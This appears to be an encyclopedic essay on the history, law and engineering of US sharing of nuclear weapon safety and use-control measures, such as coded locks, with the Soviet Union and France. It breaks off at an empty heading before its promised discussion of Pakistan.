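# Sharing nuclear weapon safety and use-control technology with France, Russia and Pakistan

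## What the devices do and what the law allows to be shared

Nuclear weapon safety and use-control measures keep a nuclear weapon from exploding by accident or without authorization. Every state with nuclear weapons needs these measures, but a weapon meant to deter must also work when its government orders its use. American engineers call this pair of requirements "always/never". An accidental or unauthorized explosion would harm neighbours and rivals as well as the weapon's owner, so since the early 1960s the United States has had to decide several times whether to help other nuclear powers prevent one, first with the Soviet Union and then Russia, and also with France and Pakistan. Some writers on artificial intelligence now treat these decisions as a precedent for sharing safety techniques with a rival state.

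How much one state can share with another depends partly on engineering, because some of the measures are outside the weapon and others are built deep into it. It also depends on an American secrecy law and one article of an international treaty.

### Three ways to lose control of a weapon

Nuclear weapon safety means preventing accidents such as fires, falls, crashes and lightning strikes from causing a nuclear explosion. It fails if a bomber catches fire on a runway and the heat sets off a nuclear explosion in the bomb aboard. Use control means preventing people without authority from deliberately using a weapon. It fails if a missile crew decides on its own to launch and the warhead explodes over its target, even though the weapon worked as designed. Physical security consists of the fences, guards, vaults, containers and vehicles around a weapon. It fails if gunmen storm a depot and drive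 away with a warhead, but use control may still keep them from readily setting it off.

Official vocabulary is less consistent. Some writers call use control "security", a word that others keep for guards and fences. *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a Department of Defense manual for the armed forces, treats it as part of safety and lists preventing deliberate unauthorized launch as the second of the department's nuclear weapon safety standards. The Department of Energy, whose laboratories design American warheads, defines use control in *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026) as systems, devices or procedures that allow timely authorized use while "precluding or delaying unauthorized nuclear detonation".

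The word "delaying" matters in that definition because no lock holds forever against someone who has the weapon, tools and time. A lock mainly gives troops time to recover the weapon. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) therefore includes recapture and recovery of lost or stolen weapons among the tasks of the same program. It also gives equal standing to "denial of authorized use", a danger that outsiders tend to forget. If a lock jams, or an enemy jams it, the owner cannot use the weapon.

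### The devices

The best-known use-control device is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock on a nuclear weapon that prevents arming until someone enters the right code. According to the Department of Defense, the code enables the weapon's "prearming circuitry", the part of the electrical system that must be active before the weapon can arm. An early version was an electromechanical switch. *Contemporary Electro-Mechanical Control Systems*, a description of the American coded switches then in service, lists the Category A PAL on the warhead of the Pershing missile, which took a single four-digit code. Category B also took one four-digit code and worked with a controller in an aircraft's cockpit. The same description treats all these switches as supplements to administrative controls. Using the weapon required a code as well as compliance with the orders and custody rules that already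 applied.

A four-digit code allows ten thousand combinations. A later type, Category F, takes a longer code and locks up after a limited number of wrong entries, so guessing is unlikely to work. Newer weapons can also carry a tamper response, which the Department of Defense manual calls an active protection system. It may detect an attempt to interfere with the warhead and then disable its critical parts. Another feature, command disablement, lets the weapon's custodians disable it themselves, for instance when they are about to lose a site. Both features ruin the weapon, which its owner accepts as better than leaving a usable one in the wrong hands.

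An environmental sensing device (ESD) keeps a weapon from arming until it senses the conditions of a real delivery, such as the acceleration of a missile. A warhead that falls off a trolley or burns in a truck never meets those conditions. The ESD is chiefly a safety device, though it also hinders anyone trying to set off a missile warhead on the ground. It would do little against a crew that launches the missile without orders, since the flight would be real, so an arsenal with good ESDs may still be badly exposed to its own officers. A PAL stops such a crew if it lacks the code.

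Two further protections concern the conventional explosive that starts the nuclear reaction. The first is insensitive high explosive, which fire, impact or a bullet is very unlikely to set off. The second is one-point safety, which by the American standard means that a detonation starting at any single point in the weapon's high explosive has at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. Insensitive explosive is worth having even in a one-point-safe weapon, because a conventional explosion can scatter plutonium over a wide area. The Department of Energy's 2026 order on security and use control therefore lists both nuclear detonation and a violent reaction of the main explosive charge as things to prevent.

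Some of the most useful measures involve no hardware. The two-person rule requires at least two authorized people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or its critical controls, each able to recognize a wrong or forbidden act by the other. Forces can also keep critical components in secure storage apart from their weapons until an authenticated order arrives. The Department of Defense counts this separation as use control, just as it does coded switches. A country without PALs may therefore still have some use control, but its weapons would take longer to ready.

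These measures affect one another. "Use control and safety are inseparable", according to the manual, because a lock adds parts and wiring to a weapon, and designers must check that these do not make an accident more likely. The Department of Energy requires designers to check how each measure affects the others and to record every trade-off in writing. Anyone who wants to fit a lock to a foreign warhead must do the same work, which requires knowing the warhead's design.

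### Four levels of sharing

Help with these measures comes at four levels, from least to most sensitive. The first is the general idea, for example telling another government that weapons can carry coded locks and that its own probably should. The second is procedures and training, such as how to run a two-person rule, screen staff or rehearse the response to an accident. The third is equipment outside the weapon, such as fences, alarms, vaults, containers and armoured vehicles. The fourth is devices built into the weapon.

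| Measure | Main danger it addresses | What a donor must share for the measure to work |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule, staff screening | Unauthorized use, sabotage | Procedures and training |
| Separate storage of components | Unauthorized use | Procedures and training, perhaps vaults |
| Fences, alarms, vaults, guarded vehicles | Theft and attack | Equipment outside the weapon |
| Protective containers | Theft, fire, crash | Equipment outside the weapon |
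| Category A PAL | Unauthorized use | A device built into the weapon |
| Category F PAL, tamper response | Unauthorized use, including by thieves | Devices built into the weapon |
| ESD | Accidental detonation | A device built into the weapon |
| Insensitive high explosive | Explosion in a fire or crash | A material at the core of the weapon, and a design to suit it |

The right-hand column gives the level at which each measure operates. Any of the measures can also be shared as a general idea. A government can say openly that its bombs carry locks that shut after a few wrong codes, and another country's engineers can then work on their own version. "Sharing PALs" can therefore mean describing the idea or supplying components, and people who argue about it do not always mean the same thing.

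Technologies at the top level differ in how much knowledge of the warhead they require. Some American coded controls belong to the delivery system. The Department of Defense lists one that requires a code before an intercontinental missile can be launched. Such a control requires good knowledge of the missile but less of the warhead. Insensitive high explosive requires the most knowledge of the warhead. It releases less energy for its weight than older explosives, so a designer who adopts it has to redesign the weapon's nuclear core, and advice on that is hard to distinguish from advice on how to build a better bomb.

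A fence can be built without any knowledge of the weapons behind it. The builder needs to know only the length of the perimeter and the terrain, and a foreign engineer who took the fence apart would learn only how it was made. Making a container requires slightly more sensitive information, because the maker must know the size and weight of the contents, but not how they work.

A built-in lock has to interrupt the weapon's own arming circuit, so either the recipient shows the donor that circuit or the donor explains the lock fully enough for the recipient to build it in alone. In the first case, the recipient lets a foreign power see its warhead, including its weak points. In the second, the donor reveals its own methods, and if its own weapons use similar locks, anything the recipient learns about defeating the lock applies to them too. Help continues after the device is delivered, because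 crews need test gear and training sets, and inspectors have to confirm over the years that the locks still work and that nobody has altered them. Part of the skill is also tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together because documents do not convey it.

American classification rules reflect the worry about the donor's own weapons. An adversary who understood a weapon's lock well enough might fire a stolen American weapon or stop the United States from firing its own. The Department of Energy's order on lock designs therefore sets up two compartments. Sigma 14 holds information about the vulnerability of American weapons to deliberate unauthorized use or to denial of authorized use. Sigma 15 holds the design and function of their use-control systems. To see material in either compartment, a person needs a specific authorization and a need to know the particular item, in addition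 to a clearance. Hardware in these compartments, including training devices, testers and handling gear, cannot leave the department without approval from the official who runs the program or a designated authority. The lock thus gets more protection than much else in the weapon.

### Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, governs American nuclear secrets. Its central category is Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines this as all information concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to generate energy. The definition is not limited to American weapons. An American engineer who comments on a foreign designer's drawings may therefore be passing on Restricted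 Data, even without sharing any American drawings.

Formerly Restricted Data is still secret, despite its name. Congress created the category in 1954 so that soldiers who only store, move and plan for weapons would not have to go through the slow clearance that designers need. It covers information that the Departments of Energy and Defense have jointly judged to relate primarily to the military use of weapons, including storage and much of safety practice. The departments remove this information from the stricter class and protect it as ordinary defense secrets. The change does little to ease sharing abroad, because the information remains subject to the same restrictions on transmission to other countries as the stricter class, according to the Department of Energy's *Formerly Restricted Data*.

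Section 141 of the Act, titled *Policy of Commission* in the U.S. Code, sets the basic rule. Until the world has effective and enforceable safeguards against the destructive use of atomic energy, the United States may exchange Restricted Data with other nations only as section 144 allows. Section 144, which comes after *Access to Restricted Data* in the Code, permits exchange in a few ways.

One route covers civil work such as reactors and excludes the design and fabrication of weapons. Another lets the Department of Defense give an ally what it needs for joint defense plans, training and compatible delivery systems. A third, under section 144(c), permits the exchange of information about atomic weapons. Its main conditions are that the partner is contributing substantially to mutual defense under an international arrangement and has already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic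 weapons. The exchange must also be necessary to improve the partner's ability to design, develop or fabricate weapons. Congress wrote this provision in 1958 with close allies in mind, and its wording is awkward for safety help. To share a lock design this way, a president would have to justify it as an improvement to the other country's weapons, which is what critics of such help tend to object to.

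Section 91(c), in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, governs transfers of hardware. A PAL is a non-nuclear part of an atomic weapon, and the president may authorize the transfer of such parts only to an ally that has made substantial progress with atomic weapons of its own. Other non-nuclear parts of a weapons *system* that involve Restricted Data may be shared only if the transfer would not contribute significantly to the recipient's ability to design or make weapons. In both cases, the stated purpose is to improve the recipient's training and "operational readiness".

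In October 1994 Congress added a legal route for sharing that does not require an alliance. Section 144(d) in the U.S. Code allows the Departments of Energy and Defense to communicate secret data to another nation when necessary to control and account for weapons material or atomic weapons, to verify a treaty, or to set common classification standards. The president must find that the cooperation serves the security of both countries and carries no unreasonable risk. According to the U.S. Code, the same amendment opened this route to Formerly Restricted Data, which until then could be shared abroad only under the provision for allied defense planning. The provision covers controlling and accounting for weapons but does not mention preventing accidents, so whether a given safety exchange fits is a matter of interpretation.

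All the routes for sharing military data and parts also require a formal agreement under section 123 of the Act, titled *Cooperation with other nations* in the U.S. Code. Help that contains no protected data needs no such agreement. A fence, a truck or a lecture on screening guards can go abroad without revealing either class of secret. Officials can also declassify a fact that they judge safe to publish, and anyone may then pass it on. The Act therefore restricts anything inside the weapon much more than general ideas and outside equipment.

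### Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The second limit comes from the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and binds the United States as a party. Article I, in the text published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, bars nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". It also bars them from giving a non-nuclear-weapon state any help or encouragement to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" such weapons, or to gain control over them.

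The ban on assistance aims only to prevent new possessors of nuclear weapons, so it does not stop one nuclear-weapon state from helping another, even with warhead design. Whether the ban covers help to a particular country therefore depends on Article IX, which defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. No later test can change a country's status. An amendment could move the date, but it would need the approval of a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party then on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

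France first tested in 1960 and the Soviet Union, whose status Russia inherited, in 1949. Article I therefore never barred the United States from helping either country with safety or locks, provided that nobody handed over a weapon or control of one. The operative limit for both is the Atomic Energy Act, which treats them differently. France was an ally with an advanced weapons program, so a president willing to make the required findings could use the routes Congress wrote in 1958. Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia could meet the alliance condition, so until 1994 the United States could offer them only help that involved no protected data. Since then, section 144(d) has offered a narrow way to go further.

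The NPT counts Pakistan as a non-nuclear-weapon state because it first tested in 1998, after the treaty's 1967 cutoff. Pakistan never signed the treaty, but Article I binds the United States and covers help to any state that missed the cutoff. The Atomic Energy Act instead uses "substantial progress", a standard a country can meet at any time, and section 144(d) does not depend on nuclear status at all. Both the treaty and the Act limit sharing with Pakistan, but the Act is more flexible because a president can open some of its routes by making findings and concluding an agreement, which would not change the treaty's cutoff. The NPT does not define "assist" or "control", and American lawyers and officials came to disagree over whether a lock for a weapon Pakistan already had would help it to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" one.

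## Telling the Soviet Union about coded locks, 1961–1963

The Atomic Energy Act allowed the Kennedy administration to give a rival such as the Soviet Union only unprotected information. American officials could still say openly that coded locks existed, and between 1961 and 1963 they told Soviet listeners so in several ways. The Soviet Union later put locks on its own weapons, but there is only weak evidence that it did so because of what the Americans said.

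### From a magazine article to a crash program

In 1961 the *Saturday Evening Post*, a popular American weekly, published an article about the locks, written with Pentagon help. Soviet diplomats could buy the magazine, but they were unlikely to infer from an article for the general public that Washington wanted their government to act on it. The locks were also not yet in general use on American weapons.

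The administration settled its own policy the following year. A memorandum of 22 May 1962 laid out options for fitting PALs to American nuclear weapons in Europe, for President Kennedy to consider before work went ahead. It appears in the Executive Office of the President's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), along with presidential science adviser Jerome Wiesner's 6 June outline of a crash program. Weapons in Europe came first because the Soviet army might have overrun some of their storage sites early in a war. American commanders had long resisted the locks because they worried that a malfunction could disable warheads in a crisis and that they would lose their independence if someone else held the codes.

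### What the missile crisis changed

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war. Officials in Washington found it curious that the Soviet Union did not put its missile forces on full alert during the crisis. The political scientist Dan Caldwell reports in *Permissive Action Links* (1987) that the Kennedy administration thought this was partly because Soviet leaders did not trust their own command procedures enough to bring the missiles to full readiness.

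American planners had mostly worried about an attack ordered by the Soviet leadership. Now they also had to consider an unauthorized attack by officers the leadership could not fully control. According to Caldwell, this concern led directly to the decision by Kennedy and his secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, to make the Soviet leaders aware of the American locks.

The administration was guessing at Soviet motives, and other explanations fit the same behaviour. The Soviet Union had far fewer intercontinental missiles than the United States in 1962, and those it had took a long time to prepare for launch. A full alert would have added little to its strength and might have provoked an American strike. The underlying worry was sound, though. Russian veterans of the operation disclosed in 1992 that Soviet forces in Cuba had also held tactical nuclear warheads. Moscow had forbidden their use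 without its permission but relied on officers to obey.

### The speech at Ann Arbor

On 19 December 1962, less than two months after the Cuban missile crisis ended, John McNaughton described the PAL system at an international arms-control symposium at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor. McNaughton was the Defense Department's general counsel and one of McNamara's close aides. He spoke only in general terms, as the law required, telling his audience that the United States was putting coded locks on nuclear weapons and why it wanted them. This is the least sensitive level of sharing.

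Officials in Moscow could easily have missed a lawyer's talk at a midwestern university, so American officials pointed it out to Soviet diplomats. This distinguishes the speech from the *Saturday Evening Post* article, because it gave the diplomats a reason to report the speech home and their superiors a reason to ask what the Americans meant by it.

The speech could also reassure Soviet leaders, who had long objected to any West German access to nuclear weapons. The American program began with weapons in Europe, where allied forces were training to use some of them. The news that these weapons would not work without an American code was welcome in Moscow, so the administration could gain something from the speech even if the Soviet Union never put locks on its own weapons.

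### Pugwash, Chicago and a film

The next channel was the Pugwash conferences, unofficial meetings that had brought scientists from East and West together since 1957 to discuss disarmament in private. American officials briefed some of the academics attending the September 1963 conference in Dubrovnik, Yugoslavia. According to reports Caldwell cites, American scientists explained the PAL system to Soviet scientists there with the administration's approval.

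The setting suited such a conversation. The proceedings that Pugwash (1963) circulated afterwards list thirteen American and eleven Soviet participants, and describe a friendly mood so soon after the treaty banning most nuclear tests. Some of the Soviet participants had links to the armed forces, including N. A. Talensky, a general who wrote on military affairs, and A. N. Tupolev, who designed bombers. The Americans included Paul Doty and Bernard Feld, both experienced in talks of this kind, and Henry Kissinger attended as an observer. Four Soviet and four American scientists signed a joint paper on banning nuclear weapons from orbit.

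Neither the titles of the conference papers nor the press statement mentions locks. The closest subject in the statement is surprise attack in Central Europe, which one working group proposed to guard against with control posts at transport centres and an exchange of resident military officers. The absence of locks is weak evidence that nobody discussed them, since the sessions were private and people at such meetings do much of their business over meals. It does mean that nobody told the Soviet Union about them by the most formal route available, a conference paper. Pugwash sent the volume of papers to heads of state, so a paper on PALs would have gone to the Soviet leadership under its author's name. Anything said in conversation reached Moscow only if a Soviet scientist chose to pass it on to someone who dealt with weapons.

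Reports also describe a 1963 meeting in Chicago where PALs came up, and an American film on the two-person rule intended for Soviet viewers. Both are harder to check than the Ann Arbor speech, which was public and has a date. If the film did reach Soviet officers, it went further than the speech, since a rocket regiment could have adopted the rule at once.

### The objection about alerts

Some people inside the American government thought the policy might backfire, because Soviet leaders with better control of their weapons would be more willing to put them on full alert in a crisis. Missiles on full alert are closer to launch, which leaves leaders on both sides less time to find out what is happening. Critics of helping new nuclear states later generalized this argument.

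The objection drew on the same reading of October 1962 as the policy did. If Moscow had avoided a full alert because it distrusted its own officers, that distrust had helped the United States during the crisis, and American advice might remove it. American practice also supported the objection, because once weapons had PALs, the United States could distribute them more widely in Europe. There was little reason to expect Soviet generals to behave differently.

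The reply that prevailed was that firm control of Soviet weapons by the civilian leadership in Moscow served both countries. A Soviet alert would be frightening, but the United States could detect much of it and negotiate with the leaders who had ordered it, whereas nobody could negotiate over a launch that those leaders had not ordered and did not know about. Weak controls would also keep Moscow from ordering an alert only as long as it felt it could safely wait. In a worse crisis it might order one anyway, with the same doubtful controls in place.

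The strength of the objection depends on why the Soviet Union held back in 1962. If the main reason was a shortage of missiles, locks would have made little difference to later alerts, and the policy did less harm to the United States than the critics feared. The administration could not know the reason at the time. It gave up a possible restraint on Soviet alerts in exchange for a lower risk of unauthorized use, without a way to measure either.

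### How far a simple idea goes

Thomas Schelling, an economist who advised the Kennedy administration on arms control, later remarked that the concept of the PAL was simple. On this view, the United States had little to withhold, and Soviet engineers could work out the details themselves.

This is a fair description of the concept. Combination locks are ancient, and the idea of putting one in a weapon's arming circuit requires no knowledge of physics. It is also useful to know that a rival has done it. A cautious ministry learns that such a lock can be made, and the lock's supporters gain an answer to generals who say that no serious army would accept one on its weapons.

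Turning the concept into a dependable device took the United States a lot of work. Early PALs had reliability problems. Although the United States had the idea first and could draw on its own weapons laboratories, it still had to treat the work as urgent. On 22 March 1963, three months after McNaughton spoke, the program received the highest national priority under the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963). In August, officials had still not decided whether to put PALs on Minuteman, the main American land-based missile. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) records that they would wait for a feasibility report and study it before deciding.

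The lock was also only one part of the system. Somebody has to generate the codes, keep them secret in peacetime and get them to the right crews in wartime, perhaps after an attack has destroyed headquarters and telephone lines. *Briefing to the Gilpatric Committee* (Howard, 1964), which William J. Howard gave in December 1964 to a presidential panel on the spread of nuclear weapons, dealt with such questions. It covered the state of the PAL program, the use of two teams in managing the codes and the conditions for sending and storing atomic information abroad. A Soviet engineer who had heard the Ann Arbor speech would have had to work out most of this alone.

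Schelling's remark therefore correctly describes what the United States told the Soviet Union, but it is misleading about what the Soviet Union still had to do. Soviet engineers needed to learn how to build a switch that survives years of vibration and cold and then opens on the first correct try, and much of that knowledge is tacit. A power with its own large weapons industry could learn this by trial and error, but a smaller power might have gained much less from the same speech.

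### Whether the Soviet Union listened

There is reasonably good evidence that the Soviet Union came to lock its nuclear weapons. Stephen Meyer, an American specialist on the Soviet armed forces, concluded in *Soviet Perspectives on the Paths to Nuclear War* (1985) that it had fitted PALs to its theater nuclear weapons, those intended for use within a region such as Europe, and comparable mechanical and electronic locks to its strategic ones. The Soviet military's files were closed to outsiders such as Meyer at the time, so his account is better evidence that the locks existed than of how the Soviets decided to install them.

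The other main witness is V. F. Tolubko, who commanded the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces from 1972 to 1985. According to American accounts of articles he published in 1984 and 1986, he acknowledged that modern Soviet missile systems had automatic functions much like those of a PAL and that the Soviet side had received the early American information. Tolubko was in a position to know about the missiles, but he also had an interest in presenting his forces as well controlled, since the West feared Soviet missiles and he was writing for foreign as well as Soviet readers. His acknowledgement that the information arrived is more convincing, because admitting a debt to the Americans did nothing for his service's reputation.

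Neither man establishes that the information caused the decision. Tolubko's articles appeared two decades after the speech and describe missiles that Soviet designers had developed in the meantime. No document has settled the question. Showing that the information caused the decision would require a Soviet paper from the 1960s in which officials cite the American locks as a reason for building their own, or at least a firm date for the start of Soviet work. If that work began before December 1962, the speech could not have prompted it, although the *Saturday Evening Post* article could still have played a part.

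The Soviet leadership had strong reasons of its own to want locks. The Communist Party had always been wary of independent power in the army. In the early years Moscow could rely for protection on keeping warheads apart from their missiles. It lost that protection, and needed another, as it built silo missiles that stood ready with their warheads attached. Soviet leaders had also lived through the Cuban crisis and understood, without American advice, what an officer with a nuclear weapon and poor communications might do.

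The Soviet locks were on strategic missiles, which is a further reason for doubt. The American crash program of 1962 concerned weapons in Europe, and by the summer of 1963 the United States had still not decided whether to use PALs on Minuteman. Soviet engineers were thus going beyond the program that the Americans had described to them. They may have extended the idea themselves, or they may have arrived at it without American help while working out how to control large missiles.

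The United States appears to have demonstrated its PALs to the British, who were much closer to American weapons work than any Soviet scientist at Dubrovnik, but the British chose not to adopt the system. Knowing about the lock was evidently not enough to make a government want one. At most, the evidence suggests that the American disclosures may have helped Soviet officials who already favoured locks, or brought forward a step that Moscow would probably have taken anyway.

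In 1965 the panel that Howard had briefed, led by former deputy secretary of defense Roswell Gilpatric, concluded that the United States should consider helping Britain, France and the Soviet Union with safety devices and with something else that censors removed from the released text. A member later recalled in an interview that the panel had discussed providing PALs to other nuclear powers, so Caldwell thinks the missing words plausibly refer to PALs.

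American negotiators were ready to tell the Soviet Union more about coded locks during the talks that led to the 1971 agreement on preventing accidental nuclear war. One of them, Sidney Graybeal, said that the Soviet representatives expressed no interest and that the Americans did not provide the information. By then the Soviet Union may have had satisfactory locks. It may also have been unwilling to discuss them, since even asking about an American lock could have revealed what Soviet weapons lacked.

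## Secret safety talks and missile aid to France from 1970

France was an ally and therefore easier for the United States to help than the Soviet Union, but the American government refused to assist the French weapons program for most of the 1960s. President Richard Nixon secretly reversed that policy in 1970. Over the next few years, American officials helped France make its missiles more reliable and held talks with it on nuclear weapon safety.

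The public learned of this in 1989, when Richard Ullman, a Princeton political scientist, described it in the magazine *Foreign Policy* after interviewing more than 100 former officials. In 2011 William Burr of the National Security Archive, a research group that gets government records declassified, published more than fifty American documents on the subject. He introduces them in the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*. Ullman and Burr agree on the outline but differ on when the help began and how much of the warhead it covered.

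### The refusal of the 1960s

In the mid-1950s, American officials began to expect that France would become the "fourth country" with nuclear weapons, after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. President Dwight Eisenhower was willing to share weapons technology with the French, but the Atomic Energy Act prevented it, and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, was uneasy about the idea. Proposals in 1960 to loosen the Act for France met opposition.

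A major fear under President Kennedy was that West Germany would want nuclear weapons. *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* (Burr, 2011) cites a letter in which Kennedy told the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that American aid to the French program would make this significantly more likely eventually. This is an early case of the endorsement objection, that helping a new nuclear state rewards it and encourages others to follow.

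Kennedy did accept a limited exchange. In 1961 the two governments agreed to share some classified information on training, military planning, protection against nuclear weapons' effects and the operation of delivery systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*. The agreement was meant to let French forces in NATO plan and train with their allies. The exchange stopped in 1966, after President Charles de Gaulle took France out of the alliance's unified military command.

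In April 1964 the Johnson White House made its opposition to a French nuclear force official in National Security Action Memorandum 294, which Nixon's aides later read as forbidding any help to the French weapons program. Less than a year later, in 1965, the Gilpatric panel suggested that the United States consider helping France with safety devices, which the White House had ruled out. The French were not asking for such help either, and had broken off discussions of nuclear safety with Washington earlier in the decade.

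### Nixon's reversal

Nixon wanted better relations with France, and he was less troubled than Kennedy and Johnson had been by the spread of nuclear weapons to an ally. In April 1969, before France had asked for anything, he used the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 47* (1969) to order a study of military relations with France, including options for nuclear weapons cooperation.

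The French request reached the Pentagon that December. France's Armaments Ministry wanted to make its ballistic missiles more reliable, guide them by the stars and improve their re-entry vehicles, the shells that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. The Pentagon took a month to report the contact, which "appalled" Helmut Sonnenfeldt, an aide to Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger. Nuclear safety came up in 1970, when the French raised the subject again.

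When President Georges Pompidou visited Washington in February 1970, he admitted to Nixon that French missiles might not reach their targets, though he did not quite ask for help. Nixon later remarked that the two countries could talk about the "nuclear question". In March Kissinger told the secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, to be guided by "the President's decision to be forthcoming". Laird was ready to help with reliability and with materials for re-entry vehicles. He had doubts about star navigation because it could make French missiles accurate enough to attack Soviet weapons as well as cities, and because other countries might react badly if they found out.

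In June Laird sent John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, to Paris to find out what the French needed. Foster shared his flight home with Gerard Smith, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Smith then wrote to Kissinger asking him not to help the French strategic program ("please don't"). He thought helping could harm the strategic arms talks with Moscow and damage relations with West Germany. State Department officials shared both worries and took the new Non-Proliferation Treaty seriously.

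These objections were stronger against missile aid than against help with safety. A more reliable French missile added to the threat to the Soviet Union, but preventing a French warhead from exploding in a fire made nobody less secure. The proposal on safety procedures was therefore less contentious inside the government, according to Burr's Wilson Center account. American officials also expected safety talks to teach them more about the French arsenal.

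The decision took almost another year. An interagency study laid out the choices, but Sonnenfeldt found it "deficient" on the reasons for helping. He wanted to know, for example, whether the aim was to raise the French to the British level, lower the British to the French level, or bring both somewhere in between. Kissinger (1971) then set out the options in *Memorandum from Henry A. Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Military Cooperation with France'*. He recommended "minimal aid" on missiles and middle positions on computers and safety, since doing nothing would look like a rebuff after Nixon's talk with Pompidou. He explained that safety help would be a "political gesture to Paris" that did not commit the United States to a major change of nuclear policy toward third countries.

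Nixon agreed, and two directives followed on 29 March 1971. National Security Decision Memorandum (NSDM) 103 covered missiles and computers. The United States would sell France more powerful computers than before and help it improve its existing missiles, but not in ways that would endanger American security or "provide France with a distinct new capability" (Wilson Center, *National Security Decision Memorandum 103, 'Military Cooperation with France'*, 1971). NSDM 104 covered nuclear safety.

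Both decisions remained unpopular in the agencies that had to carry them out. *Memorandum from Helmut Sonnenfeldt to Henry A. Kissinger* (1971) reported on 8 April that someone had leaked the computer and missile offers to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear affairs for Congress, while the State Department had still told the French nothing. A week later, *Memorandum from Henry A. Kissinger to Melvin R. Laird* (1971) ordered the two departments to inform France "as soon as possible" and to prepare guidelines in case the aid became public. The letters and telegrams had gone out by 27 April.

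### Talking about locks without describing them

Missile experts from the two countries met in June 1971, but the safety talks started a year later. The Joint Committee had to be told about them first, and senior Pentagon and State Department officials spent months winning over its chairman, Senator John Pastore of Rhode Island. Safety help had fewer opponents than missile aid, but it dealt more closely with the warhead and therefore with the secrets that the Atomic Energy Act protects.

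The guidance went out in November 1971 in *Cable from William P. Rogers to American Embassy Paris* (Rogers, 1971), which contained the text of a letter from Foster to Jean Blancard, his counterpart for armaments in the French defense ministry. The letter listed the procedures and systems that the two sides could discuss and excluded both Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data. Because Formerly Restricted Data was excluded, the American team would have to leave out much of what its own government had written about safety.

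Under the formal guidance, the Americans could explain the principles of permissive action links (PALs), the locks on nuclear weapons, but not the details. They could therefore tell an ally little more about PALs than John McNaughton had told the public, and through them the Soviet Union, in 1962. The French could, however, ask questions in private, and they also received help with procedures.

According to Burr, a State Department memorandum of 7 December 1971 suggests that the Americans would disclose some details of Formerly Restricted Data after all. How much they disclosed, and whether any of it concerned locks, is still unknown.

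The same memorandum dealt with informing the British. The United States and France had agreed to keep the talks from "third parties", but American officials kept London informed to honour an earlier promise. In 1969 Kissinger and the British defence minister, Denis Healey, had agreed that each government would tell the other if France approached it for nuclear help.

### What the safety talks produced

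The first talks took place in June 1972. State Department officials came away believing that the French took a "conservative" view of safety, meaning that they avoided risks. The officials based this belief on what the French delegation chose to tell them.

In early 1973, after a second conference, Laird reported in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon* that both sides had found the exchange useful. He wrote that French defense and atomic energy officials had taken part, that the Americans had stayed within their guidance without serious trouble, and that they could discuss more subjects without breaking it. Laird had run the program and was reporting to the president who had ordered it, so he had reason to present it well.

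The most concrete safety result on record came from the missile program. In August 1973 Foster reminded French officials of past concern about the accidental launch of a missile aboard a submarine. He said the Americans had shared that concern about their own, and "we think that that problem has gone away". Laird's summary of the missile aid also lists procedures for safe ignition. American engineers could discuss the fault itself because this help concerned the rocket, which the Atomic Energy Act restricts less than the warhead.

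French leaders seem to have cared less about the formal safety talks. In March 1974 General John Wickham, an aide to the secretary of defense, noted that French political authorities did not regard the work on safety and warhead handling as "particularly valuable", according to the Office of the Historian's *France, 1973–1976*, part of the State Department's published record of American diplomacy. A few weeks later Cotter (1974) told Wickham, in *From Donald R. Cotter, Assistant to the Secretary for Atomic Energy*, that the French mainly wanted further operational assistance. The strict limits may partly explain this, because people who already avoided risks had little to gain from a description of principles.

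Wickham was writing during a quarrel between the two governments over the Middle East war of October 1973 and energy policy. The Pentagon planned to put off new initiatives with France and to freeze or slow both the missile and the safety programs. If American officials had believed that the safety talks were reducing the danger of a nuclear accident in Europe, they would have expected slowing them to hurt the United States and its allies as much as France. Instead, they treated safety help as a favour they could take back, which gave them little leverage because France hardly valued it.

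### Safety as a heading for underground tests

In June 1975, under President Gerald Ford, Kissinger extended the safety cooperation to underground nuclear testing in *National Security Decision Memorandum 299*. He wanted to make French underground tests safer and encourage France to stop testing in the atmosphere, where explosions spread radioactive fallout. The United States could share information classified up to Secret on instruments, on containing the explosion underground and on other useful technology, but no Restricted Data. It would not accept any French device for testing. The departments had to inform the Joint Committee.

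Safety here now meant keeping the debris of a deliberate nuclear explosion below ground rather than preventing an accidental one. That protected people living around the Pacific test sites, but the directive also allowed the sharing of information that would "improve the efficacy" of the French test program. Instruments that measure an explosion help designers build the next warhead. The same technical advice could therefore count as help with both safety and weapons, and the White House chose to treat it as safety assistance.

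The new program started quickly, with a meeting on 21–24 July 1975 and another planned for October. It may have changed French policy less than Kissinger implied. Two years earlier, the French defense minister had told him privately that France would have to test underground in about two years. American help could make that move cheaper or safer, but France already expected to make it. The 1971 limits on other areas of safety did not change.

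### From missiles to warhead triggers

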